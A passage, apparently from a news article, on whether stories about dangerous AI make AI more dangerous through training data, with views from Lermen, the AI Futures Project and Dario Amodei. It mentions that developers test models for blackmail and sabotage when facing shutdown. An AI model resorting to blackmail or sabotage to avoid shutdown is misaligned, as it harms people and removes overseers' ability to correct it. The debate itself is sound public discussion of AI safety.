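
If stories about dangerous AI can make AI more dangerous, people could also try to write fewer of them. Kutasov and colleagues do not ask for this, but Lermen worries that Anthropic's explanation pressures critics of AI companies to keep quiet. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called pessimism about AI a "self-fulfilling belief" in a January 2026 essay. One reader replied that Amodei might have meant something else, such as pessimists persuading careful people to leave the industry.

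The AI Futures Project and Lermen both think the responsibility lies with developers. A company can leave a story it knows is harmful out of its training data, whereas an author who stops writing withholds only her own future work. If authors stopped writing these stories, the world would also lose their warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for blackmail and sabotage partly because people wrote about how an AI might behave if someone tried to shut it down.

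Another of Lermen's readers compared the problem to software in which writing a test for a bug made the bug more likely to appear. A programmer would try to find out how the tests were causing bugs and prevent that, rather than give up testing.
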